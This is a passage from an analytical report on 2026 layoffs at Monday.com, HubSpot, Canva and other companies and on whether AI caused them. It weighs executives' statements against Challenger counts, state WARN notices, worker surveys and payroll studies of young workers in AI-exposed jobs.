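Eran Zinman, Monday.com's co-founder and co-chief executive, wrote on LinkedIn that "this decision was not made to reduce costs or replace people with AI". He said that over nine months the company's product had moved from helping customers manage their work to having AI agents do some of it for them, and that its organization no longer fitted. He wanted fewer layers of management, more independent teams and closer contact with customers. This explains why the company would lay people off and hire at the same time, but not the size of the cut, because a company that only needs different skills would replace most of the people it lets go.

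Zinman, like Evans at ClickUp, promised to reinvest most of the savings, but only Evans credited AI with reducing the need for staff. Both companies sell agents. In October, Monday.com launched voice agents that it said could hold conversations and close sales, according to Globes' *Layoffs and AI agents lift monday.com 80% since April* (2026). Zinman therefore had much the same commercial reason as Evans to boast that agents had taken over his employees' work. That makes his denial a little more believable, though he also had about 2,500 remaining employees to reassure.

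His denial about costs is harder to accept. In its filing, Monday.com said it wanted a "leaner" operating model, and its shares had lost more than half their value in 2026 by the time of the announcement, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Monday.com is cutting 20 percent of its workforce*. Profit then rose from $1.48 a share in the second quarter (Weizberg, 2026, in Hebrew) to $2.14 in the third, when analysts had expected $1.37 (Habib-Valdhorn, 2026, in Globes' Hebrew edition). If Monday.com had immediately reinvested nearly all of its savings, the layoffs would have added little to profit. But revenue also grew 19%, and the company may need more than a few months to spend the money well.

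### Patreon and Etsy

Patreon, through which fans pay artists and other creators, laid off 93 people on July 23, about 20% of its staff. *Patreon lays off 20% of staff, and dances around AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that chief executive Jack Conte called the core business "healthy and strong" but said the market had changed profoundly in six months and Patreon needed lower costs. Conte was more open about costs than Evans or Zinman. He said AI was not replacing the staff but had "fundamentally transformed" how the company worked.

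Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, announced on August 5 that it would lay off about 220 people, or 12% of its workforce. Chief executive Kruti Patel Goyal said that neither cost cuts nor AI led to the decision, but added that "AI is changing how all of us work", as Howland (2026) reported in *Etsy slashes workforce by 12%, laying off 220*. Etsy's second-quarter revenue grew by more than 6%, excluding Depop, a clothing marketplace that it sold to eBay, but the company made a loss, compared with a profit of nearly $29 million a year earlier. The loss gave Etsy a reason to save money, although one-time items can cause a quarterly loss even at a growing company.

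Stan called Conte's position a "careful non-answer". It could be literally true and still leave out much of AI's effect. Suppose ten people answer 1,000 customer requests a week, and eight can do the same work once AI drafts the replies. The AI has not taken over anyone's whole job, but the company needs two fewer people because of it.

Whether a company lays off workers when AI makes them faster depends on how much more work there is to do. Tyler Manee runs Ability Ops, a firm with 13 employees that sets up Monday.com's software for customers. He told Kovar that in an hour AI could produce a demo that staff used to build by hand, but that it got only about 80% of the way and could not replace them. A small firm that is still finding customers can use the extra speed to serve more of them, while a larger company whose sales are barely growing has less use for it.

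### HubSpot and Canva

HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, told staff in early October that it would cut about 660 roles, or 7%. Stan (2026), in *HubSpot to cut 660 jobs as the company pivots to AI*, cited a memo in which Yamini Rangan, then chief executive, wrote both that HubSpot was moving from selling software to "delivering outcomes" for customers with AI and that the layoffs were "not driven by AI-related efficiencies".

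These statements are compatible because the first is about what HubSpot sells and the second is about how much its employees can do. Customers may want AI that finds buyers for them, and HubSpot may need different people to build and sell it, even if AI has not made its current staff more productive.

The layoffs were also an expensive way to save money quickly, because HubSpot expected charges of $65 million to $75 million, or roughly $98,000 to $114,000 per role, mostly for severance. According to International Business Times UK's *HubSpot Axes 660 Jobs as AI Reshapes Company* (2026), some employees could receive up to 30 weeks' base pay. HubSpot expected to record most of the charges by the end of December but to finish most of the cuts only by the end of March 2027. It was probably not short of cash, since its revenue had grown 20% in the second quarter. But its shares were down about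 45% for the year, and lower costs would please investors later.

On November 12, five weeks after the memo, co-founder Brian Halligan replaced Rangan as chief executive. Halligan said HubSpot may have focused too much on short-term financial targets instead of great products (Dina, 2026, *Co-founder Brian Halligan returns as HubSpot CEO, replacing Rangan*). His opinion carries some weight because he had been on the board throughout, but he was talking about the company's priorities in general, not specifically about the layoffs.

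Canva, an Australian company that makes online design software, announced on November 4 that a restructuring would affect 1,271 people, or 22% of its staff. ClickUp laid off the same percentage, but Canva's figure also includes people who would change roles or relocate. Canva would not tell Information Age how many people would lose their jobs (*Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff*, 2026). It may not have known the final number, because some people asked to move to Sydney might resign instead.

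Canva's chief executive, Melanie Perkins, said growth had slowed for the first time in a decade. In August, the company had cut its 2026 revenue growth forecast from 30% to 20%, according to *‘The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history’* (Stan, 2026). Perkins wanted smaller teams, fewer narrow specialists and fewer layers of management. She wrote that "new technology" was changing what people create and what they expect from products, but she did not mention generative AI by name.

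Hinchliffe (2026), in *Canva's AI reckoning is forcing Melanie Perkins to rethink the company*, wrote that Canva has to pay for the AI features its users now demand, and that those users can also make images with other companies' AI tools. Either pressure could lead to layoffs even if AI did none of its staff's work.

Canva's managers had been thinking about how much work AI could do. According to Capital Brief, operating chief Cliff Obrecht shared an internal note earlier in 2026 about how quickly the AI company Anthropic was releasing products, and included a search result that put Anthropic's headcount at about 2,300 to 2,500. Canva had about 5,000 employees. The note alarmed staff, and a spokesperson said the company had no plans for layoffs. Capital Brief also reported that Canva had begun grading its engineers on a seven-level scale of AI skills, where the top level was running a team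 of agents around the clock. In 2025 it had laid off most of its technical writers. Language models are good at technical writing, so that smaller cut may be a better example of AI replacing people at Canva than the restructuring of 2026.

### Business Insider

Business Insider, an online news publisher, cut about 25% of its staff on December 2. In a memo printed in *Business Insider layoffs* (Roush, 2026), chief executive Christian Baesler blamed less reliable traffic from search engines and social media, and wrote that "AI answers more and more questions directly". A reader who would once have clicked on an article in the search results may now read only the AI answer above them. The publisher then loses the advertising revenue from that visit, and perhaps a future subscriber.

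Barbara Peng, Baesler's predecessor at Business Insider, had warned that 70% of the company's business was sensitive to swings in traffic, according to *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company had already cut 21% of its staff in May 2025, and the December layoffs were its third round of 2026.

A company spokesperson said the newsroom would lose a smaller share of its jobs than other departments, as Katz (2026) reported in *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year*. That fits Baesler's explanation, because the newsroom would probably have lost the largest share if the company were mainly using AI to write its articles. But Baesler also blamed social media, which can send publishers fewer readers for reasons unrelated to AI, so it is unclear how much of the loss AI caused.

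Groupon, by contrast, was using AI-written pages to win back search traffic. AI could therefore reduce the need for staff at one company by helping it produce more pages, and at another by reducing visits to its site.

### Five claims about AI

The companies' explanations contain five different claims about AI's part in a layoff, and each needs different evidence.

- AI does the work, so the company needs fewer people. Records of particular tasks before and after the cut would test this.
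- Money moves to AI, so the company spends less on wages to pay for AI systems or the people who build them. Its accounts should show that spending rising.
- The product must change because of AI, and the company needs different people to make and sell it. Its new hires should then have different skills from the people who left.
- AI takes the customers, and the company can no longer afford as many staff. Its traffic or sales should have fallen before the cut, and customers should have moved to AI tools.
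- AI is denied as a cause. Something else, such as weak demand or too many managers, should then explain the cut.

A company can make several of these claims at once. The table compares Groupon and ClickUp with the six later cases, based on what their managers said.

| Company | Size of cut | Claim about AI | What managers denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groupon | Up to 400 positions | AI does the work, and some money moves to AI | That saving money was the main motive |
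| ClickUp | 22% | AI does the work | Cutting costs |
| Monday.com | 20% | The product must change, and some money moves to AI | Cutting costs or replacing people with AI |
| Patreon | 20% | AI denied as a cause | Replacing people with AI |
| Etsy | 12% | AI denied as a cause | Cutting costs or AI as the reason |
| HubSpot | 7% | The product must change | Efficiencies from AI |
| Canva | 22%, including moves and changed roles | The product must change, if "new technology" means AI | — |
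| Business Insider | About 25% | AI takes the customers | — |

None of the eight companies said it cut jobs mainly to move money to AI. Canva's AI features cost money to run, but Perkins did not say she was cutting jobs to pay for them.

Zinman and Rangan denied that AI was doing their employees' work, but both said it had changed what their companies needed to sell. A headline that a chief executive "denies AI is behind layoffs" can therefore mislead readers, because the executive may have denied only that AI was doing the work of staff, not that it had affected the business.

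### Did companies stop crediting AI?

The explanations in these cases moved away from crediting AI with the work. Earlier in 2026, Jack Dorsey cut about 4,000 jobs at the payments company Block and told shareholders that a much smaller team using its tools could "do more and do it better", according to Forbes' *Jack Dorsey Bets 4,000 Jobs That AI Can Replace The Org Chart* (2026). Groupon and ClickUp gave similar explanations in May. None of the six companies that announced cuts between July and December gave such an explanation, and managers at four explicitly rejected it.

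The later companies may have been describing different situations. Business Insider had lost readers and Canva's growth had slowed, so both could explain a cut without saying that AI was doing their employees' work. Managers may also have learned to avoid an explanation that frightens the remaining staff. Conte had another reason to be careful, because Patreon had just moved to protect creators from AI. Investor pressure is a less likely cause, since Block's shares rose about 22% after Dorsey's announcement.

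Some executives continued to credit AI with a lot of work. Groupon said in August that AI was resolving most of its customer support contacts, and in late November Zendesk's chief executive said AI was doing up to 90% of the company's customer service. If anything changed, it may have been how companies explained layoffs rather than what they believed AI could do.

Nine companies are also far too few to establish a trend, and two or three more that credited AI after July would change the pattern. This section includes them because they resemble Groupon and ClickUp or contrast usefully with them, not because they represent employers in general. Most sell software or run websites, and their layoffs made the news partly because reporters were looking for a link to AI.

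## What data and studies show about layoffs attributed to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that helps laid-off employees find new work, keeps a much larger count. Each month it counts the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and records the reasons they gave. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported that employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total. In the table, the AI counts come from Giella and the totals from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

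| Announced job cuts | January to November 2025 | January to November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blamed on AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| All other cuts | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% | |

AI's share of announced cuts more than quadrupled, partly because cuts for other reasons fell by half. Government cuts, which had been very high in 2025, fell 92% and accounted for more than half of the drop in the total. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in the year before, AI's share would be 12%. The number of cuts employers blamed on AI rose from 54,694 to 142,393, and this increase is therefore a better measure of the trend than the change in AI's share.

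Counts of layoffs attributed to AI are based on employers' announced plans and stated reasons. They can include cuts that employers blame on AI but would have made anyway, and they leave out hiring that employers avoided by using AI. Groupon's workforce shrank by 17% in 2025 without an obvious large layoff, so a count of announcements could miss most of that reduction, whatever part AI played in it.

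The figures also vary widely from month to month. In November, employers attributed 28% of cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). A Chinese financial news report, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), put the number of cuts attributed to AI at 20,992, the highest since May, when Groupon and ClickUp announced their layoffs. That was more than 16 times the October number, which must have been about 1,300 at most.

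Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that employers were citing AI as a reason for layoffs again after three quiet months, and that they now included consumer products makers and insurers as well as technology companies. The quiet months are consistent with how software companies avoided crediting AI with their employees' work after July. But the November figures suggest that employers in other industries were becoming more willing to give AI that credit.

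Procter & Gamble may account for much of the November increase. The company said that month that it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and CFi.CN reported that automation would make this possible. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790 cuts across all industries, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of these cuts are part of Procter & Gamble's plan, the November count includes many jobs that will not disappear for years.

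### What employers tell the state

US employers generally have to give advance notice of large layoffs under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, and some states have their own versions. Since March 2025, New York's form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and employers that tick it must name the technology. A little more than a year later, the legal publication National Law Review wrote that over 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed AI or automation. In December 2026, Giella also reported that no notice had cited AI.

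Employers nationwide blamed AI for about one in twenty of the job cuts they announced in 2025. If the same share of the 160 New York companies had blamed automation, about eight would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough, because a few large employers could account for most of Challenger's AI count and might not have filed in New York. But the form asks only whether automation contributed, which should be easier to admit than that it was the main cause.

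Part of the difference may be that investors and state officials are different audiences. A chief executive who attributes layoffs to AI in a letter to shareholders can make the company look efficient and modern. Ticking a box on a state form brings no such benefit and might lead to questions from officials or unions. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The lack of ticked boxes is therefore weak evidence that automation played no part in New York's layoffs, but it is a reason to be cautious about what employers tell investors.

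Other states are also seeking better information about AI's role in layoffs. A Connecticut law that took effect in October addresses AI in layoff notices. On September 30, California's governor signed a law that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. It takes effect in July 2027, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law does not change which layoffs require a notice. ClickUp did not appear among California's notices after its May layoffs, so the new law might not cover a similar cut.

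A New York bill would go further by requiring private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce. It was still waiting for the governor's signature in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). These reports could reveal jobs that disappear without a mass layoff, if employers disclose more in them than they have through the checkbox.

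### What workers report

*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers in late July and early August for Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 95% said they had not. About 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to AI.

Three percent of the roughly 160 million payroll jobs in the United States is nearly five million. Challenger has counted only 214,218 AI-attributed cuts since it began tracking them in 2023. Some of the gap must come from layoffs that employers never announced or never linked to AI. Some may come from workers who wrongly blamed AI, since employees rarely see how managers chose whom to lay off. The 3% also represents fewer than 40 respondents, so a few mistaken answers would change the national estimate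 by hundreds of thousands.

### What payroll records show

Payroll records show who has a job but not why someone lost it, so studies that use them don't rely on the stated reasons for layoffs. The best-known is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses records from the payroll provider ADP to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, those firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month.

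The economists scored each occupation by how susceptible its tasks are to automation by language models and sorted the occupations into five groups by score. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in this age group fell about 11% in the more exposed jobs and rose about 10% in the less exposed ones.

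Suppose each set of jobs started with 100 young workers. The exposed jobs would now have 89 and the others 110. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would also have 110, and 89 is 19% below that. The 19% is therefore the gap between the two groups, while the number of young workers in the exposed jobs fell 11%.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy, describes the same pattern within two exposed occupations, one of which is customer service, where Groupon was cutting staff. Employment in customer service fell among young workers but was fairly stable or grew among older ones.

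The study is weaker evidence about layoffs than its headline number suggests, because the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people in exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left or lost jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. That rate combines resignations with dismissals, so a fall in resignations could hide some increase in layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention research by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California.

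If AI mainly reduces hiring, a company's workforce should shrink gradually as it doesn't replace people who leave. Groupon's 2025 reduction fits this pattern better than its May 2026 layoffs do. But Groupon has not published the ages or occupations of the people who left in 2025, so it is hard to tell whether AI was responsible.

### Could something else explain the gap?

Critics of the study's first version, released in August 2025, offered other explanations. Google economists, for example, blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and industries that rely on borrowing may stop hiring at the same time as they start using AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. It grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026,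 and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs.

The economists also tested such explanations by comparing occupations that were otherwise similar. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
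| Exposure to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. The last two estimates are also uncertain enough that the true gap could be zero. Perhaps employers wanted fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or perhaps AI itself reduced demand for them, since language models are good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

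The strongest sign that AI matters is that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but not consistently in those where they mostly work alongside it. The economists classified the occupations using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Neither interest rates nor education would obviously produce this pattern. The economists still call their results descriptive, partly because some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

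*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses data from the government's monthly household survey. Fairlie and Wu expected any harm from AI to new graduates to show in the summer of 2026, when graduates were looking for work and more employers were using AI than ever before. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in June, July or August compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree.

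This doesn't directly contradict the Stanford result. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a shop instead counts as employed, so the number of young programmers can fall without raising the unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu also checked for graduates who wanted work but had stopped looking. Including them made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

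Hiring across the US economy was weak in any case. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). When employers hire few people and dismiss few, young workers suffer most because they are the ones trying to enter the workforce. AI could add to that problem without being its main cause.

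### Evidence from Canada

In a January 2026 Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette found that employment had generally grown since ChatGPT's release, both in occupations exposed to AI and in others. They could not tell whether more recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions with the United States.

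A later Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported the result for young people. The research organization Signal49 pointed out in *AI on the Horizon* (2026) that employers in Canada had been hiring less regardless of exposure to AI. If hiring falls just as much in jobs that AI can barely do, something other than AI is probably causing most of the decline.

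The Bank of Canada did find that since 2019, the risk of unemployment has risen for workers in highly exposed jobs relative to those in less exposed ones. This is mainly because unemployed people have found it harder to get the highly exposed jobs. Workers in both groups have lost or left their jobs at about the same rate. This matches the Stanford study's conclusion that any effect so far has come through hiring. But the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot explain all of the increase.

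Signal49 also cites a Statistics Canada finding that almost 90% of businesses that adopted AI reported no change in their number of employees. This suggests that large AI-related cuts are unusual. But the figure is a poor guide to the heaviest users, because it covers all adopters, and many of them may have done little more than give staff a chatbot, while ClickUp had about 3,000 AI agents.

### Are employers AI washing?

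One reason to suspect AI washing is that crediting AI lets a company present a layoff as progress instead of admitting to a problem such as weak sales. Companies that sell AI agents can also use the claim as advertising. The evidence adds to the suspicion, because no employer ticked the box on New York's layoff notices that attributes job cuts to automation, and payroll records do not show workers in AI-exposed jobs leaving at a higher rate.

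The counterargument is that the technology has changed quickly. By late 2026, leading AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A company with such agents may actually need fewer engineers, even if the same claim would have been absurd in 2023. Research also lags behind the technology. The Stanford data end in June 2026, just after Groupon and ClickUp announced their cuts, and cover more than three years when agents were much weaker.

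The job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026 together equal less than 0.1% of US payroll jobs. Even if AI caused every one of them, the effect would be far too small to stand out in national employment figures. Some companies could therefore be telling the truth about their own layoffs even though economists find no widespread displacement.

An agent's performance in a test or demonstration is weak evidence about a particular layoff, because the company still has to connect the agent to its systems, check its work and deal with the cases it gets wrong. Agents are most capable at software engineering, but Groupon was also cutting salespeople and human-resources staff, and investors can learn little about those jobs from evidence about coding.

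Some layoffs fall between AI washing and replacement, because managers cut jobs they expect AI to take over later. Procter & Gamble's plan runs to 2030, and Groupon wanted most of its cuts finished three months before its deadline for the voice agents. Managers may sincerely believe in the technology but be wrong about when it will be ready.

An employer that attributes layoffs to AI should be able to say which work has changed. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast both want layoff plans to name the work that AI changes. Someone could check a claim like "Agents now answer most refund requests, so we need 20 fewer support staff", but a plan to become "AI-native" is too vague to check that way.

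Share-price moves, such as Groupon's small rise after its filing, are a poor substitute for such details. A sound study would compare many AI-attributed layoffs with similar layoffs that companies explained differently, adjusting for market-wide moves. Even then, a rise would show what investors expected from AI, not whether AI was doing the work.

### Why national data cannot settle one company's case

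Brookings, a Washington research institute, explains that most studies of AI and employment combine a score for each occupation with data on how many people work in it. The score describes what AI could do in a typical job in that occupation. A customer service agent's job gets the same score whether the company has excellent AI systems or none, so the score cannot be used to tell whether an employer is AI washing.

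Even a perfect national estimate would not show whether AI replaced the work of the people laid off at Groupon or ClickUp. Suppose 100 companies each cut 100 jobs and attribute the cuts to AI, but AI replaced the work at only 30 of them. The best possible study might conclude that AI caused 3,000 of the 10,000 cuts without identifying the 30 companies. US payroll data are also a poor fit for Groupon because most of its employees worked outside North America.

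Comparing companies that adopt AI with companies that don't gives more direct evidence of how AI affects jobs. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) make this comparison in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, using data from 41 countries, and separate two possible effects of adoption. AI can make a company more productive, which may lead it to hire more people, and it can take over some tasks, which reduces the need for the workers who used to do them. A company could therefore lay off support staff because of AI and still end up with more employees.

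AI's effect on employment is hard to isolate because companies choose when to adopt AI, and that choice may depend on how well they are doing. Groupon launched Project Foundry in a quarter when its billings were falling. If it later employs fewer people than a similar company that did not adopt AI, the AI agents may be the reason, but so may the weak sales that made management want to change the company.
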